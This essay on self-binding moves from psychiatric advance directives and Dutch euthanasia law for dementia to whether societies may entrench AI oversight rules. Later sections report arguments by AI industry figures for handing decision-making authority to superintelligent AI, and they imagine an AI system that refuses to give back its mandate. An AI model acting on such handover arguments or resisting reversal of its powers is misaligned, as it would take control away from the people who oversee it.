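Gergel and Owen identify a person's true self by a recognisable consistency of values and beliefs over time, which mania can interrupt. P, the former electrician, normally cares about his family, his safety and his property, but when manic he gives his possessions away. Gergel and Owen contrast him with Jon Elster's example of an academic who takes his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. A friend could reason with the academic because he wants both to flirt and to behave, but P feels no such conflict when manic, so a friend would have no competing desire to appeal to.

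Acting out of character can be a sign of illness, so if a careful man suddenly gives away his furniture, his doctors have reason to check whether he is ill. But people also break with their past for good reasons. Someone who leaves a strict religious community at fifty abandons lifelong values, and nobody should use a letter they wrote at thirty to force them back. P's case differs because P's thinking is impaired, so the appeal to an authentic self also depends on capacity.

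Some articles defend self-binding as *self-paternalism*. People resent paternalism because it replaces their own idea of their good with someone else's, but Helen chose the warning signs, the drugs and the maximum length of treatment herself. This is a good answer to the charge that her doctors are imposing their values on her, but it doesn't address Helen's own complaint that she doesn't want to go. People can normally withdraw their consent, as a boxer may leave the ring even if he agreed to the fight last month.

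Three of the reviewed articles reply that treatment under a directive is merely *soft* paternalism, which overrides only choices made without capacity. That would explain how Helen differs from the boxer. But soft paternalism would also let doctors protect a patient who lacks capacity and never wrote a directive. On this view, doctors mainly learn from the directive how Helen wants to be helped, and it adds much less to their reasons for using force.

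### Two selves, or two people

The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone could choose neutrally between a person's conflicting selves. In a lecture on self-command in the early 1980s, he described women who ask their obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during childbirth. Some also ask the doctor to keep the gas mask out of reach, because they know they would use it. If such a woman then begs for the mask, the doctor can't dismiss the request as not really hers. She knows better than anyone how much it hurts, and she made the plan when she was not in pain. Schelling compared the problem to weighing the interests of two different people, and found no general way to settle it.

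People can easily call whichever self they agree with the true one. One opponent of self-binding in the survey by Gergel and colleagues enjoyed being manic and reported being happy and productive while manic. This person found severe depression far more destructive, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment of both. A psychiatrist who prefers a patient calm cannot prove that the calm self is the true one.

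Schelling's objection defeats the appeal to a true self, but a doctor can still compare two wishes by asking whether either rests on a factual mistake, how long each is likely to last, and which decision would be harder to undo. The woman in labour fully understands her situation, so her doctor has a good reason to hand her the mask. Helen believes that going without sleep will not harm her, but it has harmed her before.

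The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a deeper doubt about whether the two wishes belong to the same person in the way that matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memory, intention and character for example, and that this connection comes in degrees. Critics of advance directives have used this idea to argue that if a woman with advanced dementia has almost no psychological connection to the person who signed her directive, it may have little more authority over her than one signed by a stranger.

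One of Parfit's examples shows that the idea can also favour the earlier wish. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to consent. If she sees him as a different man, she may feel that he cannot release her from a promise she made to her young husband. But she might equally question whether the young man had the right to give away land that would belong to someone else.

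If the doubt about identity were taken this far, it would undermine much more than advance directives. A woman with dementia still owns her house and draws her pension, and her daughter still visits her as her mother, all because she is treated as the same person. The doubt is even weaker in P's case, because he recognises himself and remembers earlier episodes when he is manic, and the change is reversible. Gergel and Owen conclude that worries about a permanent change of person hardly apply to him. They add that he remains the same person in law throughout, with the same human rights, even if illness interrupts his values.

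### Mill on slavery and experience

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued against enforcing slavery contracts. He reasoned that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom. A man who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom once and gives up every later use of it, so enforcing the contract would defeat the purpose of letting him choose. Mill denied that anyone could be "free not to be free". He also doubted whether any other contract, except perhaps one about money, should leave people with no way to back out.

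Critics of self-binding argue that a directive is void for the same reason, because the patient gives up the liberty that made her consent valid. The objection would be convincing if Helen's directive overrode her competent refusals for the rest of her life, but it does not override them. When she recovers, she regains all her freedom and can revoke the directive.

Mill made a less famous but more troublesome argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He held that people are generally the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for anyone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future. He trusted judgements based on actual experience, especially present experience, but not those formed before the experience and impossible to reverse after it. P has been through about twenty admissions and can rewrite his directive after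 the next one, so the exception hardly applies to him. But someone who writes a directive about dementia has never had it, and will be unable to revise the directive after finding out what it is like.

### The patient who is there now

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser also doubts that people can know enough to bind themselves. As Srebnik and Kim summarise her view, people cannot know what they will want from future health care because they cannot fully know the circumstances in which they will need it. She concludes that a patient's current wishes should take precedence, with or without capacity. Srebnik and Kim reply that people who write psychiatric directives generally have substantial experience of the treatments they are choosing. This reply applies to P and Helen but not to Margo.

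Dresser objected to Dworkin's argument about Margo. Margo still enjoys her days, and a doctor who lets her die of a treatable illness takes those days away for the sake of values she no longer holds. This is a powerful reason to treat Margo but a much weaker reason to leave Helen alone, because a patient's present interests can differ from her present wishes. Helen wants to stay at home, but it is in her interest, this month as well as next year, to sleep and to keep her savings.

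In a 1999 article, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agreed with Dworkin that a person's values matter more than her pleasures, but denied that people with dementia lose their values as early as he supposed. She argued that valuing something requires thinking it worth caring about, so that one would see it as a mistake to stop, but doesn't require grasping one's life as a whole. One of her examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but took pride in helping with a psychologist's research. He still had values of his own, though he needed other people's help to act on them.

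If Jaworska is right, carers should follow such a patient's present values for as long as he has them, even where his directive differs. On her argument the earlier wish still takes over, but at a different point, since people in the last stages of dementia may no longer value anything in this sense. Her argument is also a poor guide to mania, because at the height of an episode Helen values her new shops intensely but doesn't grasp the facts about her illness.

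### The disability-rights objection

Most of the case for Helen's earlier wish depends on a finding that she lacks capacity. In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN convention on disability rights, rejects the use of such findings. It separates *mental capacity*, a person's decision-making skills, from *legal capacity*, the ability to hold and exercise rights. Everyone has legal capacity, and a state may not take it away because someone decides badly. The committee objects that assessors apply capacity tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume to judge the inner workings of the human mind. It tells states to abolish forced treatment and to respect people's decisions at all times, including in a crisis.

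The committee has not softened its position much since then. In a 2025 statement collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it referred to the general comment when criticising guardianship in North Korea.

The committee does accept advance planning as a form of support. It wants the person to decide when a directive takes effect and when it ends, and to state both in the directive. Helen could therefore name a week of short nights as her trigger, without any assessment of her capacity. But if she then refused to go to hospital, the committee's ban on forced treatment would protect her refusal. The committee describes advance planning as useful when people may be unable to communicate their wishes, but Helen can communicate hers. States must respect her "will and preferences", but her earlier and later ones conflict, and the general comment contains no rule for choosing between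 them.

Many people who have lived through episodes of illness want their earlier wishes to override their later ones. One respondent in the survey by Gergel and colleagues had given staff permission to detain them, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Another, whose suicidal plans returned with each episode, wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". Opponents also appealed to their rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

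The supporters' answers are good evidence that some of the people the committee wants to protect disagree with it. The committee may still be right about capacity tests, and a majority of patients cannot consent on behalf of the rest. But if directives are voluntary, people who refuse to be bound need not write one. The charge of discrimination is also weaker when the patient has asked for the assessment herself and listed the signs that assessors should look for.

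Her request may not be entirely free, however. Some supporters described their ill selves in harsh and even stigmatising terms. Gergel and colleagues suggest that they may have been exaggerating to distance themselves from their illness. Patients may also commit themselves to treatment because they have absorbed other people's contempt for mental illness, a possibility that also appears in the literature Stephenson and colleagues reviewed. A facilitator could ask about this during drafting, though the patient may not recognise it.

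### What recovery adds

After a manic episode, Helen can say whether her doctors were right to detain her. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone made this kind of *retrospective endorsement* part of what he called the "thank you" theory, which would justify involuntary treatment partly by the expectation that the patient will be grateful after recovering. According to Gergel and colleagues, a small body of research has found that a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment was justified.

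A patient's later approval is not enough to justify the use of force. She may thank her doctors because she wants to go home, or because months of treatment have worn down her resistance, as can happen to members of a cult. Her doctors must also act before they know what she will say, so they can only predict it. If she has had repeated episodes, though, they may be able to base that prediction on her past responses. Her approval of her last two detentions would be good evidence of what she will think of a third, while if she condemned both, her doctors have a strong reason not to detain her again.

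Schelling might object that the recovered Helen is no more neutral than the manic one, since she wrote the directive and sides with herself. That is true, but since writing it she has learned how it feels to be taken from her home by strangers. Jessica, the patient in the published case, kept her directive but changed what it said about the police. Because she recovered, she could revise the directive she had suffered under, and could have revoked it.

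### A directive whose author never returns

A patient with advanced dementia will never give that verdict. Dutch law allows a doctor to end the life of a patient who can no longer express her will, if she requested this in writing while competent. No patient has a right to euthanasia, and a doctor may always refuse.

Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the case that tested this law. A woman whose mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia learned that she had Alzheimer's disease. She wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent. In January 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right". By the end of that year she often said at home that she wanted to die, but "not now".

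After she moved to a nursing home, its geriatrician asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she said that things were not that bad yet. Another doctor found her cheerful. By then she was no longer competent to decide about euthanasia, and her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive.

After consulting two independent doctors, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in the 74-year-old patient's coffee, with the family's knowledge. The patient drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip, and during the injection she woke and tried to sit up. Her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the dose.

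Five bodies ruled on what the doctor had done.

| Body | Ruling | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The doctor had not taken due care | The directive was unclear, and she should have stopped when the patient resisted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | The directive was ambiguous, and she had not tried to discuss her plan with the patient |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning | She had prepared thoroughly and sought advice |
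| District Court of The Hague | The doctor had taken due care | A duty to confirm the wish with an incompetent patient would make the directive pointless |
| Supreme Court | Upheld the District Court's ruling and quashed the warning | Doctors may interpret a directive in the light of the circumstances |

The Supreme Court's procurator general had brought both appeals to clarify the law. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* explains that the leading opinion among doctors seemed stricter than the law, which had left them uncertain. In its judgments, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) set several conditions for following a directive in advanced dementia:

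- The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in a state of advanced dementia in which she can no longer express her will.
- Nothing she says or does may show that her actual condition differs from the one she described.
- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, although dementia alone can cause such suffering.
- There is reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand, not just one.

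Buijsen explains that once a patient can no longer form a will, a statement she makes against euthanasia does not automatically cancel her directive. Answers such as "not now" can still be evidence of how she feels. The doctor has to weigh them but need not obey them as if they were a competent refusal.

The Dutch rules only partly match Dworkin's view, because they require evidence that the patient is suffering now as well as the earlier wish. This requirement partly addresses Dresser's concern for the present patient. A contented woman like Margo would probably not qualify for euthanasia in the Netherlands, even if she had signed a request for it earlier.

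Buijsen criticises the Court's reasoning. The law applies to a patient who is "no longer capable of expressing her will", which, read literally, describes only someone in a deep coma. The geriatrician read it so broadly that she said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said she did not want to die. The Court favoured the broad reading, relying on parliamentary documents about twenty years old, and did not mention the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Buijsen accepts that the Court may have reached the best interpretation, but thinks it did not show this convincingly.

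His criticism matters especially because the patient cannot complain afterwards. If doctors misread Helen's directive, she loses some weeks of freedom and can then tell them, a tribunal and her sister what they got wrong. Dutch law relies on the independent doctors beforehand and a review committee afterwards. The committee can decide whether a doctor acted carefully, but nobody can find out whether the patient would have approved.

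After the ruling, doctors received looser guidance in November 2020 (DutchNews.nl, *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients*, 2020), but few have used it. In 2025, doctors carried out euthanasia on 499 people with dementia, and the review committees handled 11 cases in which the patient was no longer competent to ask for it (NL Times, 2026). In a document of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, members of the VVD party contrast the six such cases in 2024 with the large number of people who hold a directive. Between 2012 and 2019, before the guidance changed, Buijsen counts 947 cases of euthanasia in dementia, of which only 14 rested on a written directive.

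Doctors may be reluctant to end the life of someone who cannot confirm the request, but these figures alone do not prove it. Many people who hold a directive never develop dementia, or die of something else first. The review committees' annual report, Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*, also leaves out refused requests, which the committees think may outnumber those granted.

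### Which justifications need recovery

A person who never recovers cannot endorse the directive in retrospect, or answer Mill's objection by revising it after living under it. The appeal to an authentic self also becomes much weaker. P's family can say that he is himself again each time he recovers, but after a permanent change the earlier self has only the claim of having come first, so Schelling's doubt about choosing between selves fully applies again. Self-paternalism still explains whose plan the doctors are following, but the person who made the plan can no longer tell them it was a mistake.

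Precedent autonomy holds up best, because Dworkin's argument for it never depended on the person recovering. But it justifies less than he thought. The earlier wish has to concern something central to the person's values, and she must have known enough about the future she was planning for. If Jaworska is right, the wish also should not apply until she no longer has values of her own. Even then, following it is much safer when other people can see that she is suffering now, because present suffering is a reason to act whether or not she later approves. If a directive would end a contented life, the earlier wish is the only reason to follow it, and that is not enough to justify an irreversible decision.

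An institution that does not expect to recover its judgement is in a similar position to a patient with dementia. It cannot count on being thanked later for a binding rule, so it has to justify the rule by what it knew when it wrote it, and by harm that independent people can still detect when the rule applies. Even this justification assumes that the institution is binding only itself.

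## Whether a society may bind the people who come after

Helen's directive restrains only Helen, but an oversight rule written in 2026 would mostly restrain other people: the regulator's future staff, later legislatures and voters who are now children.

Jon Elster defines precommitment strictly, so that Ulysses meets the definition but a public agency rarely does. He changed his mind about how much it matters that constitutions bind people other than their makers. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he treated a constitution as a way for a society to bind itself, though he noted that each generation wants to bind its successors and stay free of its predecessors. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's essay, he gave more weight to the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too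 stark, but closer to the truth than the view that self-binding is the essence of making a constitution. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

An old example of political self-binding supports Seip. Elster quotes Spinoza, who cited the book of Daniel as evidence that Persian kings had no power to repeal established laws. In that book, officials persuade King Darius to sign an irrevocable decree against praying to anyone but him, because they know Daniel will break it. When Daniel does, Darius spends the rest of the day trying to save him, then has to send him to the lions. The American constitution of 1787 contains a worse case, in two provisions on which enslaved people had no vote. One stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the other, in Article V, barred any amendment to that clause until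 then.

People who write an AI rule may have similar motives. A large developer might support strict testing because it can afford the cost and a future rival cannot. A government that expects to lose the next election might want to limit what the winner can do. One check is whether the people who write the rule will have to live under it themselves. A testing rule that applies from next month is less suspect on this ground than one that begins in 2032, after the officials who wrote it have left office.

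### The earth belongs to the living

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but must pass it on undamaged. From mortality tables he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law should expire after that time. Elkins and his co-authors later found that constitutions typically last about that long.

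Jefferson expected the objection that later people can always repeal a law they dislike. He did not think repeal was a fair substitute for expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have stopped wanting it. His argument poses a problem for entrenching an oversight rule, since entrenchment adds to these obstacles.

Madison answered that the dead leave improvements as well as laws, and that people who enjoy the improvements take on some obligation in return. With AI, the generation that writes the rule also builds the systems it governs. If that generation leaves its successors machines they may be unable to control, it arguably owes them some protection, and they would have little reason to object that the same people left them both the machines and the protection. But Madison's argument supports a duty to leave successors something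 useful, and an outdated rule may not be useful.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defends constitutional limits in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy*. He concedes that a constitution, unlike an ordinary promise between two parties, binds later generations without their consent. But he argues that some such limits do not reduce democracy, because they protect the procedures through which people deliberate and decide. A rule requiring elections every four years stops the current majority from cancelling the next election and gives the next majority its chance to govern.

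Holmes's defence fits some oversight rules better than others. It fits rules that keep reviewers in practice, preserve a way to shut systems down or guarantee independent evidence. These resemble the rule about elections, because later voters will need those things to control AI at all. A permanent limit on the computing power of AI models, by contrast, is an ordinary policy about risk. It may be a good policy, but later voters could reject it without losing their ability to govern themselves.

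The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the Ulysses comparison itself. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he discusses a guest who gives a friend his car keys at the start of a party and tells her not to return them if he is drunk. He also imagines a woman who, after much doubt, settles on a religious belief, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. When her doubts return and she asks for the books, she can still reason, unlike the drunk guest, so a friend who refuses her is taking sides between two reasonable views. Waldron thinks most constitutional disputes about rights are like hers. People disagreed when they adopted the limit, and they still disagree when a later majority wants to change it, so the limit's supporters have no right to treat the change as a lapse of reason.

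Much of the politics of AI will fit Waldron's second story. Voters in 2035 may accept more risk than voters in 2026 because they value cures more highly or fear unemployment less, and neither reason would show that their judgment is impaired. A loss of supervisory capacity is closer to the story about the party, because an examiner can measure it. If reviewers used to find 88% of planted errors and now find 40%, their confidence that the rule is unnecessary deserves the same caution as the guest's confidence that he can drive.

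Waldron also points out that the friend with the car keys only has to keep them, whereas a court applying a vague constitutional right must decide what the right means. A society that gives judges such a text submits to their judgement rather than just carrying out its own earlier decision. The requirement to repeat 5% of the tests is like the car keys, but a law requiring "meaningful human control" would leave most of the decision to whoever interprets it.

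Jed Rubenfeld, in *Freedom and Time* (2001), thinks people govern themselves by making commitments and living by them over many years, and that a nation can do this across generations. He rejects Jefferson's premise that a people governs itself only when it follows its present will, because someone who drops every plan when a new impulse arrives is not especially free. On this view, successors should keep a commitment because it is theirs, whether or not anyone predicted that they would be drunk, mad or stupid.

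That makes Rubenfeld's account more respectful than the comparison with Ulysses, but also harder to apply to AI. It requires people to recognise the earlier commitment as their own, and the doubts about personal identity in dementia are more serious for a nation because it has no single memory. Americans have argued over free speech for more than two centuries, and many regard it as part of who they are. Few people will feel that way about a testing schedule that a legislature passed in a hurry in 2027. Over time, they might come to feel that way about a broad principle that people must be able to overrule AI, but their support for the schedule would have to rest on its usefulness.

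### When later citizens are worse at judging AI

If later citizens are less able to judge AI, their vote to repeal the rule is weaker evidence that the rule is no longer needed. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 why majorities can be good evidence. If 101 legislators each have a 60% chance of being right about such a question and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

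If all 101 instead rely on the same AI briefing, which is right 80% of the time, each legislator is a better judge than before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because all 101 votes rest on one opinion. The members of a later legislature could therefore each be better informed while the legislature as a whole is less reliable. The calculation leaves out everything else that legislators know, but it doesn't depend on anyone becoming less intelligent. If the members of the legislature that writes the rule all took their view of the danger from one company's presentation, their vote in favour was weak evidence too.

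Bad collective judgement also harms other people. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that a defendant has a right not to face a jury that ignores the evidence, and that citizens have a similar right against incompetent political decisions. People at risk from a dangerous model could make the same complaint about a legislature that abolished testing on the basis of a faulty briefing.

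But besides providing evidence, a vote expresses each citizen's equal claim to a say in how they live. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), answers the argument from expertise by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know more about diet than her neighbours, but she has no right to decide what they eat. Similarly, a legislature in 2026 may have understood AI better than its successors and still lack the right to decide for them.

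If repealing a commitment requires two-thirds of the votes, one legislator who wants to keep it can cancel out two who want to end it. Defenders of such a supermajority rule might accept this inequality for the sake of safety, but they should not describe the rule as neutral.

People who declare others incompetent tend to gain power by doing so. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to decide who could register to vote. Registrars could choose the passage and judge the answer, and they used this discretion mainly against Black citizens until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in much of the region. The UN committee on disability rights objects to capacity tests for patients on similar grounds. With AI, the people best placed to declare the public incompetent work for the companies that build it or the agencies that regulate it, and those companies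 and agencies would have more freedom if everyone believed them.

Competence to answer a technical question does not settle who should decide what to do about it. A trained reviewer deserves far more trust than a voter on whether the AI summaries have missed serious faults. But everyone who bears the risk or waits for the cure should have a say in how much risk to accept for faster medical research. Voters already make such choices in other fields. For example, they can choose between a new runway and a quiet suburb without being able to inspect a jet engine, as long as someone honest has inspected it.

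The division is useful but not exact. If reviewers must find 65% of planted errors to pass, someone has decided that missing 35% is tolerable, and that is partly a judgement about whose safety matters. The legislature should therefore set the pass mark and leave the marking to examiners. Voters also need technical help. If their only account of a model's safety comes from that model, they still have the right to decide but lack the information to use it well. This favours commitments that protect the supply of independent evidence over commitments that reduce the weight of later votes.

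### The argument among AI leaders in November 2026

Expecting people to judge badly can also support the opposite conclusion, that they should leave the decisions to AI. In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether humanity should ever do so.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic favoured giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with the company's discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters of this view argue that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, keeping humans in control would be unreasonable and perhaps immoral. They compare such AI to self-driving cars,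 which they say people should prefer once statistics show they are safer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He argued that greater efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify losing self-government. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

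Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. He called the first "a terrible idea", as Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). He had a "mixed" view of the second, giving the examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he thought more AI autonomy in such work was often clearly desirable and would save many lives.

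Some of his earlier remarks fit this distinction better than others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes his prediction in 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will give humans orders. Mills explains that he was talking about who would direct scientific research, though the prediction sounds like a forecast about government. In February 2026 he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI, referring to decisions on which lives and safety depend. He has also said there will be many cases in which people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which is close to Estlund's point. A 2024 essay of his is harder to reconcile with the denial. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is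 a large part of governing. He offered this as one possibility and noted that the distribution could be derived from human values.

Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans.

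Altman and Amodei both rejected a gradual handover in almost the same words, with Altman calling it a "terrible idea". They have said less about what would stop one. According to the Straits Times, Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on AI building its own successors but did not say where the limits should be. Anthropic had meanwhile told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The general statements by Wang and Altman would be just as hard to enforce as Amodei's.

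Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry believe AI will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments, though they don't want it to. He described this shared belief in a Harvard lecture in October, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) with a note that the views were only his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy". He argued that believers had overestimated the speed of the change, since AI had put fewer people out of work than they would have predicted. But he admitted that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

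Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives an example of the resignation that Ball describes. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. One conversation is little evidence of how common the view is. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, which he defines as giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. The view that Axios attributed to Anthropic's staff concerned only some decisions, so a person could hold it and truthfully deny supporting a handover as Williams defines it.

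The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that AI companies are already making the choice for everyone. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he argues that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would. His claim about how people would vote is hard to test, and voters have often accepted technologies they never asked for. But if he is right that the companies could make people obsolete, their engineering decisions might bind later generations more tightly than any statute, with no means of repeal.

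A handover could also happen without anyone proposing it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People would still hold elections and sign approvals, but they could not tell what they were approving. A promise never to give power to AI would not prevent this, because people could lose control without breaking the promise.

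### What can be undone

Supporters of oversight can argue that their rule leaves later people free to change their minds, while a handover may not. If voters in 2035 find the testing rule was a mistake, they can repeal it and approve the waiting models within weeks. Reversing a handover of government to an AI system, however, may require that system's permission, and an AI that enforced its own mandate could refuse indefinitely.

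Jefferson's principle supports this argument, even though he opposed perpetual laws. He held that the living have the earth in usufruct, which means they may use it but not use it up. He thought a generation therefore may not leave debts that it cannot repay in its own lifetime. The principle seems to rule out even more clearly a generation giving away the next one's power to decide.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on measures that "preserve optionality", prepare for a fast reaction or show what is coming, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He adds that these are no longer enough. The acceleration that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects would leave less time to use the options these measures preserve. The paper also gives a reason to settle some hard-to-reverse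 decisions early, because people have more reason to agree on fair terms when they do not yet know who will hold the most power.

The argument from reversibility has a gap, however, because an open choice is valuable only to people who can tell when to use it. In an example with invented numbers, a government is considering whether to hand permanent control of some function to an AI system. The handover has a 70% chance of being beneficial, with a gain of 10, and a 30% chance of being disastrous, with a loss of 30. Keeping human control permanently counts as zero. The government can also wait for an investigation, which subtracts 1 from the result, and then follow the reviewers' advice. Strong reviewers approve 90% of beneficial handovers and 10% of disastrous ones, while weak reviewers approve 60% and 40%.

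| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Hand over control now | −2.0 |
| Keep human control permanently | 0 |
| Wait, then follow strong reviewers | +4.4 |
| Wait, then follow weak reviewers | −0.4 |

Waiting is by far the best choice when reviewers are strong, but it is slightly worse than never handing over control when they are weak, so in that case the option to decide later is no longer useful. A government that expects its reviewers to become less skilled therefore cannot defend an oversight rule merely as a way to keep the choice open. It must also preserve their skill or admit that it is proposing a lasting ban on handing over control.

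Oversight can also do irreversible harm. Repealing a rule doesn't help a patient who has already died waiting for a drug to be approved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the regulator to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In an ordinary year, the notice does little harm and gives outsiders time to prepare. In the pandemic, the rule may have led to deaths, though the regulator also needed time to read the data.

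A strict rule may also preserve fears that later people do not share. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited these vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament could have repealed this by a simple vote, but it did not drop the attendant requirement for light vehicles until 1896. The fear was reasonable when heavy steam engines shared the roads with horses, but it made less sense as the vehicles changed. This form of human oversight came to mainly prevent people from finding out how useful cars could be.

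These drawbacks are good reasons to limit how long a review may take and to let people revise the rule. They are weaker reasons to accept a permanent transfer of power, because most of the benefits come from letting AI do particular tasks. A country can let AI design its drugs and drive its cars while elected people keep the power to stop either. But a task is hard to take back once nobody remembers how to do it, so some people have to keep practising it even after AI does it better. People who think AI would also govern better must accept a larger risk, because permanent government by AI cannot be fully tested while people can still reverse it.

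### Repeal with independent judgement

A rule could let later people decide but require them to obtain independent judgement first. A legislature could repeal the testing rule by an ordinary majority at any time after a panel had examined the evidence without relying on the systems under review. Panel members would qualify by passing a test with planted errors. If nobody in the country could pass, the legislature could seek judgement from abroad, for instance from a regulator whose staff had kept in practice.

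The panel would answer only technical questions, such as how many serious faults the AI summaries had missed in the past year. It would not recommend for or against repeal, and the legislature could repeal the rule even after a gloomy report. The US National Environmental Policy Act works similarly. Since 1970 it has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but it leaves the decision to the agencies.

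This condition answers much of the objection about equal standing. Later citizens keep their votes, no minority can block repeal, and nobody has to declare a generation incompetent. The condition would be fairer still if the legislature of 2026 had to obtain the same kind of report before adopting the rule. Waldron might still object that the earlier legislature has chosen which evidence its successors must hear, but they remain free to disagree with that evidence.

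The condition does less to address the drawbacks of rigid oversight. Critics of the environmental law complain that its studies can take years and that opponents use lawsuits to delay projects. Companies would use the same tactics against an AI panel when its findings were unwelcome, and campaigners would use them when it seemed likely to clear the way for repeal. A six-month deadline would help, provided the legislature could vote on an unfinished report. Whoever appointed the panel would also have some of the registrar's power, so the legislature could let several bodies nominate members and publish everyone's test results.

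Requiring an independent report before repeal could block repeal permanently if no qualified person were left anywhere, or if every foreign regulator relied on the same AI models. The testing rule therefore needs another route to repeal. Sweden amends its constitution by two identical votes in parliament with a general election between them. A similar procedure could let later generations repeal the rule without the report, but parliament would have to state openly at the first vote that nobody had been able to check the evidence. Voters could then elect a parliament that would stop the repeal.

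A confident and mistaken public could still use that procedure to abolish testing. Leaving the procedure out would be safer, but one generation could then hold all later ones to its rule because they had failed a test it designed. The procedure could be narrower for decisions that are harder to reverse. Two votes and an election might be enough to end the testing of new models, while any permission for an AI system to govern would expire after a few years unless people renewed it. The expiry date would protect people only if enough of them could still do the system's work when the permission expired.
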